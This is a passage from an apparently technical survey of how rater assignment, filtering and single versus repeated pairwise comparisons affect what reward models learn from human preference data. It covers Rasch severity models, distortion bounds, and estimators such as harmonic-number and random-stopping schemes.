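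Work queues can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a vendor releases a batch of prompts when it is morning in Manila and night in Nairobi, raters in Manila may finish most of it. Language queues send Portuguese prompts to raters who read Portuguese, and their tastes may differ from other raters' for reasons unrelated to the language. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much either kind of queue distorts a reward model.

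Raters can also undo a random assignment by skipping prompts. If both groups in the example receive medical prompts at random but the detail group skips half of those it receives, the observed share favoring the concise answer rises from 60 to 70 percent. Skipping is a normal part of data collection. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for which the vendor Scale AI sent each task to three to five people. Fewer than 10 percent of the tasks had under three usable judgments, because some raters skipped tasks they felt unable to rate and others marked both responses as invalid.

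In the same dataset, raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6 percent of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or that raters may favor whichever response they read last. Randomizing the order of each pair would have ruled out the first explanation.

### An experiment with mismatched prompts

Few experiments have varied which raters judge which prompts and then measured the effect on the reward model. The closest, also by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, simulates raters who each have one of two objectives. It uses Anthropic's HH dataset, in which raters judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for each set based on the other objective. With both kinds of label, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control how often a rater's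 objective matched the type of prompt, from 50 percent (no relation) to 100 percent (as in the original data).

Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective. The basic reward model received the rater's objective as an extra input, which ordinary reward models lack. An "adversarial" model computed one set of features for both objectives and used a separate output for each objective. To discourage the model from relying on the type of prompt, its training penalized features from which a second network could guess the objective. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons, in percent.

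| Objective matches prompt type in training | Basic, mismatched tests | Adversarial, mismatched tests | Basic, matched tests | Adversarial, matched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| 70% | 58.4 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.6 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 68.4 |

As the match grew tighter, both models got worse at predicting raters' choices on the other type of prompt, and ended up not far above chance. But their accuracy on matched prompts rose, so a developer who tested only on those would have picked one of the worst designs.

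The last two rows matter most for someone planning a collection. When a tenth of the judgments came from mismatched raters, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched prompts rose by 5.4 points, about half the gain from full randomization. The basic model gained only one point. With no mismatched judgments, the adversarial method didn't help. Assigning a small share of prompts at random may therefore improve accuracy a lot, but only for a model designed to use those judgments.

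These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to human raters because the added labels were synthetic, the two objectives sometimes conflict sharply, and the reward models were small networks on top of a fixed language model. As of late 2026, no comparable experiment appears to have randomized the assignment of real people and trained a reward model on each version.

### Free constants and connected designs

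Overlap also puts scores on a common scale. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a coding prompt scores of 2 and 1, and two answers to a medical prompt scores of 5 and 4. Adding 3 to both coding scores wouldn't change the model's predictions for these comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that every prompt has a free constant of this kind, because raters compare only answers to the same prompt. The network's shared parameters will determine a value for each constant, but no judgment directly supports it. This doesn't matter when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but it does when the developer keeps every answer that scores above 3, or concludes from average scores that a model is better at medicine than at coding.

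Rating scales can similarly confound a rater's strictness with the quality of the responses. Suppose Ana gives one batch of responses an average of 3 out of 7, and Ben gives another batch an average of 5. Ana may be stricter, or her batch may be worse. If they rated no responses in common, and no other raters link them through shared responses, we can't tell which explanation is right from their ratings alone.

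Testing agencies face this problem whenever examiners grade essays or interviews. Their usual answer is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre described in 1989. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, adapt it to AI responses. A simple version is:

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a response rating k rather than the next one down. θ is the quality of the response, δ the difficulty of doing well on the criterion (such as accuracy or coherence), ρ the severity of the rater, and τ the difficulty of reaching rating k from the one below. If θ is 1 and δ and τ are 0, a strict rater with severity 0.5 chooses the higher of the two ratings 62 percent of the time, and a lenient rater with severity −0.5 does so 82 percent of the time.

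The model can separate severity from quality only if the design is connected, meaning that shared responses link all the raters directly or through other raters. If nothing links Ana's and Ben's batches, we can add 1 to Ana's severity and 1 to the quality of everything she rated without changing any prediction. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a page in the manual for Facets, a program that fits these models, gives an example with students. Students 1 and 2 belong to one connected subset and score 0.09 and −2.25, so student 1 is 2.34 units more able. Student 11 belongs to another subset and scores −0.45, but the gap of 0.54 between students 1 and 11 is meaningless because the program printed one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well.

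Large datasets can also split into disconnected subsets. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, a study of a British medical examination, found that its 142,030 marks formed one connected set. The marks from one pair of exam sittings were also connected, but those from another pair split into 19 separate subsets. All three of the three-sitting combinations tested were connected.

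It is best to look for breaks during collection, when moving a few raters between batches can still repair them. Afterward, an analyst has to make an assumption instead, such as that the batches are equally good or, if raters were randomly assigned to batches, that the groups of raters are equally severe on average. The second assumption is reasonable for two groups of 500 people but not for two individual raters like Ana and Ben.

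Raters can be connected with few extra judgments. When most examinees can have only one rating, *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends that all raters also grade the same small set of examinees. This gave the smallest standard errors among the designs it compared in which only some examinees got two or more ratings. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, used in *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) to compare AI and human raters, has a similar structure. Its 11,143 human raters labeled 50,070 comments, and the original scale is based on 70 reference comments with more than 200 sets of ratings each. Shared prompts could connect raters in a preference dataset in the same way.

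### What adjusting for severity can and cannot fix

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to summaries of news articles for OpenAI. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. In the raw averages, a summarizer trained on human-written news summaries ranked above one trained with human feedback. A simpler statistical model with no rater terms reversed that order. The many-facet model changed the ranking further, and only this further change can reflect the adjustment for raters.

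Even that change is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the many-facet model separately for each system that wrote summaries, because a version that also included the systems could not separate all the effects. The adjusted ranking therefore depends on the separate scales having the same zero point. They also had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right.

Other researchers now also use the model on AI data. Niu, Bradley and colleagues apply it to the DICES safety ratings in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and AI raters of summaries. Niu and colleagues warn that if the model fits the data poorly, the adjustment for severity can be invalid even when the design is connected.

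For preference data, the model's main limitation is that it gives each rater a single severity. Severity cancels out when a rater compares two responses, because a strict rater marks both down by the same amount. This is an advantage of comparisons over ratings, but it also means that correcting for severity would leave the shares of 84 and 36 percent in the earlier example unchanged. The two groups in that example differ in whether they prefer brevity or detail, not in how strict they are. An analyst could add a term for how each group responds to length, but separating it from the effect of the topic requires people from at least one group to judge both topics.

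### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues propose connecting prompts directly by asking raters to compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. The Bradley–Terry formula allows this because it needs only two scores. Such comparisons would determine the free constants, but the main argument for them is that raters would make fewer mistakes.

The reasoning is that people choose more reliably when the gap in quality is large. Suppose the scores of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and a rater picks the better answer with the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives. The rater will then be right about 67.5 percent of the time when comparing two answers to the same prompt. If the average score also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, answers to different prompts will usually lie further apart, and the rater will be right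 about 72.5 percent of the time when comparing them. Sun and colleagues prove this advantage more generally, assuming that the scores for each prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked shape (though their center and spread may vary) and that raters' accuracy rises with the gap, but more and more slowly.

The experiments used an existing reward model in place of human raters. New reward models were trained on 40,000 simulated comparisons and used to pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the original model scored the picks. Training on comparisons across prompts gave better picks than training on same-prompt comparisons for six language models on two datasets. The advantage was largest when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst of ten answers.

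The results are encouraging, but a simulated rater has a single scale for all prompts by construction. A person choosing between a good recipe and a mediocre explanation of a tax form may have no stable preference, or may choose the topic they find more interesting. Some of the extra correct answers will also reflect differences between prompts, which don't help a model choose between two answers to the same prompt. Because one reward model made all the judgments, the experiment included no differences in taste. Comparing across prompts would not stop the brevity group from dominating the coding data.

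### Dropping disagreement

Developers often collect several judgments per prompt and then reduce them to one label, which can distort the data further. In HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), raters scored each pair from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the 10 percent of tasks where those scores were more than two points apart, the same filter that HelpSteer3-Preference later used. It then averaged the three scores, rounded the result, and dropped every task that came out at 0, another 22 percent. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after the first step and 0.878 after the second. The final dataset had 7,118 pairs.

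Together, these rules keep a task with three usable scores only if all three favor the same response. Since raters couldn't choose 0, three scores that include both signs and span at most two points must be a mix of −1s and 1s. Their average rounds to 0, so the rules drop the task. High agreement in the final data is therefore largely a result of the filter.

Suppose each prompt in the earlier example gets exactly three raters, and a rule of this kind keeps only the prompts on which all three agree. If a share p of raters prefers the concise answer, all three choose it with probability p³ and all three reject it with probability (1 − p)³. Among the prompts that are kept, the log-odds in favor of the concise answer are therefore exactly three times the original.

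| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | Score difference before | Score difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 60% | 77% | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Coding, mostly the brevity group | 84% | 99% | 1.66 | 4.97 |
| Medical, mostly the detail group | 36% | 15% | −0.58 | −1.73 |

The filter turns a modest majority into a strong one under random assignment, and under the biased assignment it also magnifies the false difference between topics. HelpSteer2-Preference was probably affected less, because many tasks had four or five raters, so a dissenting rating could be dropped without discarding the task.

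Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose 95 percent of people agree on half the prompts and people split evenly on the other half. If three raters judge each prompt and only unanimous judgments are kept, 86 percent of the clear prompts survive but only 25 percent of the divisive ones. The divisive prompts' share of the data falls from a half to less than a quarter. Chance determined the labels on the divisive prompts that remain, and those labels don't show that people disagree.

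Filtering still makes sense because careless ratings harm reward models. Wang and colleagues also wanted to avoid training on tasks where they couldn't determine the preference with confidence. Their best model scored 94.1 percent on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others in October 2024. But each RewardBench task treats one response as better, so a high score shows little about how well a model represents divided opinion.

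By Coyne's distinction, if raters are supposed to apply the designers' standards, disagreement is mostly error, and a single label per prompt makes sense. If they are supposed to reveal what a community thinks, the disagreement is part of what the designers want to measure, and Coyne recommends passing on the percentage instead. Keeping all three judgments as separate records has the same effect on the Bradley–Terry loss. Under random assignment, the reward model would then learn a difference of 0.41 instead of 1.22.

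## Can the population's average preference be recovered from one comparison per rater?

The population's average preference generally cannot be recovered from one comparison per rater, even if a developer assigns prompts at random and hires unlimited raters. These comparisons show how often people choose one response over another, but two populations can make the same choices at the same rates and still differ in which response has the higher average utility.

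### A vote that goes the wrong way

Suppose each person values each response on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses between A and B by the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the person's own utilities in place of the scores. The number β, called the inverse temperature, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 0 everyone picks at random. Now take β = 10 and two groups:

| | Share of people | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
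|---|---|---|---|
| Mild group | 60% | −0.2 | 11.9% |
| Strong group | 40% | +0.5 | 99.3% |
| Whole population | 100% | +0.08 | 46.9% |

A has the higher average utility but loses the vote, the kind of reversal Aiyer and Shao warn about. With a million raters, the standard error would be only 0.05 percentage points, so the developer would choose B with great confidence.

This happens because the Bradley–Terry formula is a logistic function, which is steep near zero and then flattens. A gap of 0.2 moves a person's chance 38 points away from 50 percent, while a gap two and a half times as large, 0.5, moves it only 49 points because no chance can exceed 100 percent. The mild group therefore pulls the vote 22.8 points toward B, and the strong group pulls it only 19.7 points toward A. If the function were a straight line, the pulls toward B and A would be in the ratio of 0.12 to 0.20, and A would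 win.

Less reliable choices would help here. At β = 1, A wins 51.9 percent of comparisons, and it keeps its majority until β reaches about 7.5. If people never made mistakes, A would win exactly 40 percent, and the vote would not reflect how strongly anyone felt.

Better analysis can't solve this problem, because a different population can produce the same data. If everyone in a second population valued A 0.0125 below B, they would also choose A 46.9 percent of the time, but B would be better for all of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that such pairs of populations exist unless the function linking utility gaps to choices is linear.

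### What a single Bradley–Terry fit recovers

When a prompt has several responses, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that minimizing the loss gives higher scores to responses that win more often. At the minimum, the loss has zero slope in each response's score, which happens only when the model's predicted share of wins for that response equals its actual share, and the predicted share rises with the score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. Real reward models share parameters across responses, which can cause further ranking errors. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank a response below one that every rater likes less.

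Unlike average utility, a Borda score depends on which alternatives the developer happened to generate. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people, β = 1 and utilities on a wider scale:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
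| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the pool of alternatives. Response 2 has the highest Borda score if response 3 makes up 2 percent of the pool, but response 1 has the highest if response 3 makes up 4 percent, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

To see how often this could happen, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and used a model of choice to infer different groups' utilities from their answers. For 306 questions, changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top choice. These counts are only a rough guide because the utilities were not measured directly.

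People with different preferences can still fit a single Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition. It must be possible to attach a positive number h to each response to a prompt so that, for every pair the raters compare:

odds of choosing y over y′ = h(y) / h(y′)

Equivalently, the same odds could arise from drawing the winning and losing responses independently, each from its own distribution. The three-response example does not meet the condition. Response 1 wins 49.8 percent of comparisons with response 2, and response 2 wins 52.0 percent of comparisons with response 3. The condition then requires response 1 to win 51.8 percent of comparisons with response 3, but it wins 57.5 percent. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the condition fails, training finds the Bradley–Terry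 model closest to the observed shares, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often.

However, a good fit doesn't show that the average preference has been recovered, because any data on just two responses satisfy the condition, including the vote that B won with 53.1 percent.

### How much utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion:

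distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of what the method chooses

A method's distortion is the worst value of this ratio over all populations with utilities between 0 and 1, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best response. When each person gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

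(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about β/2 for large β. The table compares it with the upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for Borda. The bound therefore also applies to standard reward learning when the language model maximizes the learned reward without constraint.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
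|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true figure for Borda lies somewhere between these bounds. For large β it is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum.

The proof of the minimum uses a population that splits evenly on every pair of responses. With β = 10 and 100 responses, about 20 percent of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The other 80 percent give the special response 0 and all others 0.05. The small group almost always chooses the special response and the large group chooses it 38 percent of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other responses also split evenly. The data therefore can't show which response is special. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that this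 remains true even if the collector chooses each new pair based on earlier answers.

The special response has an average utility of 0.197, and each of the others has 0.040. A method that can only guess gets 0.042 on average, so the special response's utility is 4.7 times as high. This ratio approaches 5 as responses are added and the large group's utilities shrink. A Bradley–Terry model that gives all 100 responses the same score fits these votes perfectly.

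Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum exactly. It looks for a probability mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, rather than giving each response a score. If one response beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the mixture contains only that response. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the mixture spreads the probability over all three.

Its guarantee uses two straight lines to bound how far the chance of choosing the better response exceeds one half. For a utility gap d between 0 and 1, the excess is at most (β/4) × d, where β/4 is the slope of the probability curve at d = 0. The excess is at least (1/(1 + e^(−β)) − 1/2) × d, which uses the slope of the line joining the curve's values at 0 and 1. At β = 10 the slopes are 2.5 and 0.5, so a unit of utility can add five times as many votes when it comes in small gaps as when it comes in one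 large gap. The mixture that Nash learning chooses gets at least half the votes against the one with the highest average utility, so its average utility can be lower by at most this factor of five. The proof for Borda uses both bounds twice, which squares the factor.

### When the starting model matters

Developers usually penalize a language model for moving far from the reference model, the one they started with. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under this penalty, measured against the best model that stays equally close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that standard reward learning, by contrast, can have distortion that grows exponentially with β under the same penalty.

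In a similar example with β = 10, all but one person in 5,000 value response a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. The remaining person values b at 1 and the others at 0. Suppose c makes up 99.995 percent of the responses drawn for comparison, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Because of the few people who prefer b, it beats c in 0.0245 percent of comparisons, while a beats c in only 0.0223 percent, so b gets the higher score. If the reference model almost never writes c, training selects between a and b, and it selects b even though the average utility of a is 500 times higher.

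The example needs an enormous mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those the reference model writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. For a version of reward learning that caps extreme rewards, they find that, in a representative range of penalties, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times a bound on the mismatch (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a response). Without a mismatch, distortion is of order β, as it is for Nash learning. The paper concludes that differences between users do not usually make RLHF break down. A developer can keep the mismatch small by sampling the responses for comparison from the reference model.

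### What changes with a second comparison

If each person compares two or more pairs, the lower bound no longer applies to every method, because a method can look for patterns within each person's answers. Suppose we ask people in the population with 100 responses to compare response X with Y and then X with Z. About 31 percent choose X both times if it is special, compared with 25 percent if it is ordinary (assuming that a person's errors are independent). This difference makes the special response detectable, although it still wins only half of its comparisons.

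The bound persists for Borda, standard reward learning and Nash learning, which use only the total votes for each pair. Gölz and colleagues prove this for every method that gives little probability to a response that loses to all others. They adjust the example so that the special response narrowly loses every head-to-head vote. These methods then avoid it, however many comparisons each person makes. Collecting more comparisons per rater can therefore remove this limit only if the developer also changes the training method to take into account which comparisons came from the same rater.

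### Unknown variance and discarded data

A natural repair would be to estimate how much people differ and correct for it. For small differences, the correction depends mainly on the variance of the utility gap between people:

average chance ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap

Here σ is the logistic function, σ″ measures its curvature, and the gaps are in units that already include β. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information linking judgments to raters, no M-estimator can recover this variance consistently, that is, with an error that vanishes as data accumulate. M-estimators choose parameters that minimize an average loss over the data, as nearly all reward model training does. Knowing which pairs of judgments came from the same person is enough to overcome this problem. Repeated comparisons and response times are other possible remedies.

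Richer data create another difficulty for direct alignment methods, which train a language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Suppose every comparison goes to a panel with one person from each of several equally common types. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that recovers the best policy for average utility using only the comparisons on which the whole panel agrees. It works because the odds that everyone chooses A, given that everyone agrees, are the product of the individual odds, so the log-odds are β times the sum of everyone's utility gaps.

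In the opening example, each panel would have three people from the mild group and two from the strong group. The log-odds among unanimous panels would be 3 × (−2) + 2 × 5 = 4. Dividing by the five people and by β = 10 gives 0.08, the correct average gap. But only about one panel in 590 would be unanimous, so each usable comparison would require more than 2,900 judgments. The filters described earlier, which require unanimity among randomly chosen raters, don't recover the average gap this way, because each panel must represent the whole population.

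With more than three types, Shirali and colleagues prove that every consistent loss of this kind has to discard the comparisons on which people disagree. A developer must therefore give up consistency, give up most of the data, or train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores. The last option takes more computing and storage, and the developer has to know each rater's type.

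Shirali and colleagues found a modest gain from unanimous labels in an experiment with the language model Llama-3-8B. They simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on one random type's label per comparison agreed with the true average utility in 89.6 percent of test cases, compared with 93.9 percent for one trained on unanimous labels. The comparison favors unanimous labels because the simulation kept asking all three types about each pair until they agreed, which would cost far more with real people.

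### How bad are typical cases?

The distortion bounds describe populations constructed as worst cases. Gölz and colleagues consider β = 4.6 plausible, since a person would then choose the worst possible response over the best in 1 percent of comparisons. They call the resulting bound of 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee, but it still allows a loss of more than half the achievable average utility.

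Measured losses have been much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. For each of six overlapping groups, they divided the best average rating that a fixed mixture of coffees could achieve by the average rating that Nash learning achieved. The ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. An untrained mixture with equal amounts of each coffee did better, at 1.12, because learning from everyone's votes raised average utility in the population but lowered it in several groups. A method that was given people's groups and could serve them different mixtures reached 1.08. These numbers are only suggestive, because four coffees are far simpler than the range of possible AI responses.

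Distortion also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. In the opening example, A might have an average utility of 0.58 and B 0.50, a ratio of 1.16. With the same gaps and votes, the averages could instead be 0.20 and 0.12, a ratio of 1.67.

### Is average utility the right target?

Saying that the vote in the opening example gives the wrong result assumes that a gap of 0.5 for one person matters two and a half times as much as a gap of 0.2 for another. Choices alone cannot establish this. If we rescaled everyone's utilities so that each person's preferred response counted as 1 and the other as 0, B would have the higher average.

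Shirali and colleagues defend averaging partly on technical grounds. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes neither their choices nor which response has the highest average utility, but it can change which response has the highest product of utilities or is best for the worst-off person. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid this kind of ambiguity, and they argue that unequal weights would need a strong justification. But they call the choice of target a social and policy question, and accept that policymakers might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

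Others think the distribution of utility matters as well as the total. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

Borda favors responses that are acceptable to most people over those that a narrow majority loves and many others dislike, which is a reasonable aim for one assistant serving millions of people. The usual objection is that it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One values a long summary at 4 and a short one at 0, another has the opposite tastes, and the third values both at 0. All three value a medium-length summary at 1. With β = 1, the medium summary has the highest Borda score but the lowest average utility, 1 compared with 1.33 for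 each of the others.

One comparison per rater doesn't reliably identify the majority's preference either. Under majority rule, B should win the opening vote because 60 percent of people prefer it. But if the mild group preferred B by only 0.02, its members would choose almost at random, and A would win 67 percent of comparisons even though most people still preferred B. A developer who wants either a count of the people who prefer each option or an average of their utilities has to collect more information.

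## How many judgments per rater, or which extra signal, would be enough?

In theory, a developer can recover the population's average preference by having each rater make the same comparison several times, or by asking once and recording how long the choice takes. The number of repeats needed depends on how reliably people choose and how small a difference in average utility the developer wants to detect. Nobody appears to have tried either method on real people judging AI responses.

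### Repeating one comparison

Aiyer and Shao work out how many repeats are necessary. In their setup, a study draws n separate contexts, each consisting of one user and one task, such as a particular person who wants a lease summarized. For each context, the study picks two models, and the user compares them d times. Preferences can differ between people and tasks in any way, but β is known, and each repeat is an independent draw from the Bradley–Terry formula. Aiyer and Shao look for the smallest d that lets a finite number of contexts rank the models correctly with high probability, as long as the models' average utilities differ by at least a set amount.

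Repeats help because they show how often each person chooses A. If that chance is p, then:

utility of A − utility of B = (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p))

Averaging these differences over contexts gives the average utility gap, whereas averaging p gives only the vote share. The right-hand side is hard to estimate from a few choices.

Suppose we estimate a person's utility gap by using the share of comparisons that A won in place of p, and limit the estimate to between −1 and 1 because true gaps can't be larger. The limit biases the estimate. For example, if β = 1 and the true gap is 1, the person chooses A 73 percent of the time. The limit lowers the estimate to 1 when they happen to choose A more often than that, but doesn't raise it when they choose A less often. The estimate is therefore too low on average, by about 0.09 with 100 repeats and 0.009 with 10,000. The number of repeats needed to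 detect a gap thus grows in proportion to 1/gap², so a gap one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

Adding raters can't make up for too few repeated judgments from each one. Aiyer and Shao's proof uses a population in which slightly more than a third of people have a gap of 1 and the rest have a gap of −0.5, so the true average is just above zero. The limit noticeably lowers only the first group's estimates, which brings the calculated average below zero. Adding people then makes the wrong ranking more certain.

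### The harmonic-number estimator

Without the limit, a person who chooses A every time gets an infinite estimate. Aiyer and Shao avoid this by replacing logarithms with harmonic numbers, H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H(0) = 0. These grow like logarithms but stay finite. If A wins W of the d comparisons:

estimate = (1/β) × (H(W) − H(d − W))

Leaving out the factor 1/β, suppose a person has a true chance of 0.8 of choosing A and makes three comparisons:

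| Wins for A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Estimate | 1.83 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.83 |

The expected estimate is 1.07, while the true log-odds are 1.386. With ten comparisons it is 1.36. It improves this fast because the log-odds equal an infinite sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The expected estimate equals the sum of the first d terms. At p = 0.8 the first four terms are 0.6, 0.3, 0.168 and 0.102, and those after the tenth add up to only 0.03. The missing part shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats needed grows only in proportion to log(1/gap). Another of the paper's methods keeps the limited estimates but corrects each one with a lookup table. The number of repeats it needs grows at the same rate, but its guarantee requires more contexts.

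No method can improve on this rate. The chance of any particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so the data determine only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. The log-odds are not a polynomial in p, so two populations can match on all these averages and still have average utility gaps of opposite sign. With d = 1, this is the impossibility result for one comparison per rater. As d grows, the gaps that can go undetected shrink exponentially.

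The rate does not show how much the number of repeats depends on β. For a gap of 0.01, the paper's formula guarantees that the harmonic estimator succeeds with about 28 repeats at β = 1, but with about 1,050 at β = 4.6, the value that Gölz and colleagues consider plausible. The proven minimum at β = 4.6 is only seven repeats, so the true requirement could be far below the guarantee. In the earlier example with β = 10, where A had the higher average utility but lost the vote, the harmonic estimator still favors B, on average, with nine repeats per person and switches to A with ten.

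### Stopping at random

A developer can keep the average number of repeats small by varying the number of repeats between contexts. In the infinite sum, p^k is the chance that A wins all of the first k comparisons. We could therefore add 1/k for each k at which A has won every comparison so far, and subtract 1/k for each k at which B has. The result would be right on average, but only if there were no limit on the number of comparisons.

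Aiyer and Shao's solution is a "Russian roulette" estimator, which draws a random number of comparisons in each context and divides each term in its sum by the probability of reaching that term. This gives later terms more weight, which compensates for the contexts where sampling stopped early. With the settings in their experiments (β = 1), 57 percent of contexts get one comparison, 18 percent get two and 25 percent get three or more, for an average of at most 2.3. By my calculation, the same rule would average about 5.3 comparisons per context at β = 4.6.

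### What the simulations found

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on two kinds of simulated population, each with five models to rank. The first is synthetic, with a setting that controls how strongly people disagree about two of the models without changing any average. For the second, they started from real Chatbot Arena votes, sorted the prompts into 30 groups, fitted scores for each group, and rescaled the scores into utilities with averages 0.005 apart. The table gives the smallest number of repeats, among the values they tried, at which each method would rank all five models correctly given unlimited contexts.

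| Population | Smallest gap | Limited estimates, averaged | With lookup table | Harmonic | Random stopping: maximum (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, up to 70% of full disagreement | 0.015 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 (1) |
| Synthetic, full disagreement | 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 4 (1.84) |
| Synthetic, full disagreement | 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 12 (2.24) |
| Arena, original mix of prompts | 0.005 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 (1) |
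| Arena, least favorable mix | 0.005 | 96 | 16 | 4 | 4 (1.84) |

One comparison per context was enough in the milder cases, including the original Arena mix. Repeats became necessary there only after the researchers reweighted the prompt groups, by up to a factor of five, to mislead the simplest method. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary leaderboards, but the simulation gives every prompt in a group the same utilities, so it leaves out differences between people who ask similar things. It also uses β = 1, which makes choices noisy and so helps a simple vote.

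Small gaps still require a great many contexts. On the least favorable Arena mix, the harmonic estimator found the correct ranking in 60 percent of runs with 32 repeats in each of 100,000 contexts, or 3.2 million comparisons. Random stopping with a cap of 32 succeeded in 64 percent of runs with fewer comparisons, about 2.3 million, but it needed a million contexts.

### People remember their answers

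These results depend on each repeat being an independent draw, but a person who sees the same two responses again may remember their first answer. Suppose someone has a 0.8 chance of choosing A the first time and then repeats that first choice nine times. The harmonic estimate is either 2.93 or −2.93, and its expected value is 1.76 instead of the true log-odds of 1.386. More repeats raise the expected value further. If everyone behaves this way, the population average is the vote margin multiplied by a constant, and the developer has paid for nine extra judgments per person that add no information.

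Waiting between repeats should help. In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. This suggests that asking how strongly raters prefer an answer adds some information, although the sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

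We would expect an agreement rate of 68 percent if people chose their preferred response 80 percent of the time on every pair. We would expect the same rate if they had firm preferences on 36 percent of pairs and flipped a coin on the rest. A third round would not separate these explanations, because both predict three identical answers 52 percent of the time. Four identical answers would occur 41 percent of the time under the first explanation and 44 percent under the second. A longer wait between rounds would reduce the problem of memory but also give people's tastes more time to change.

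### Answers without a settled preference

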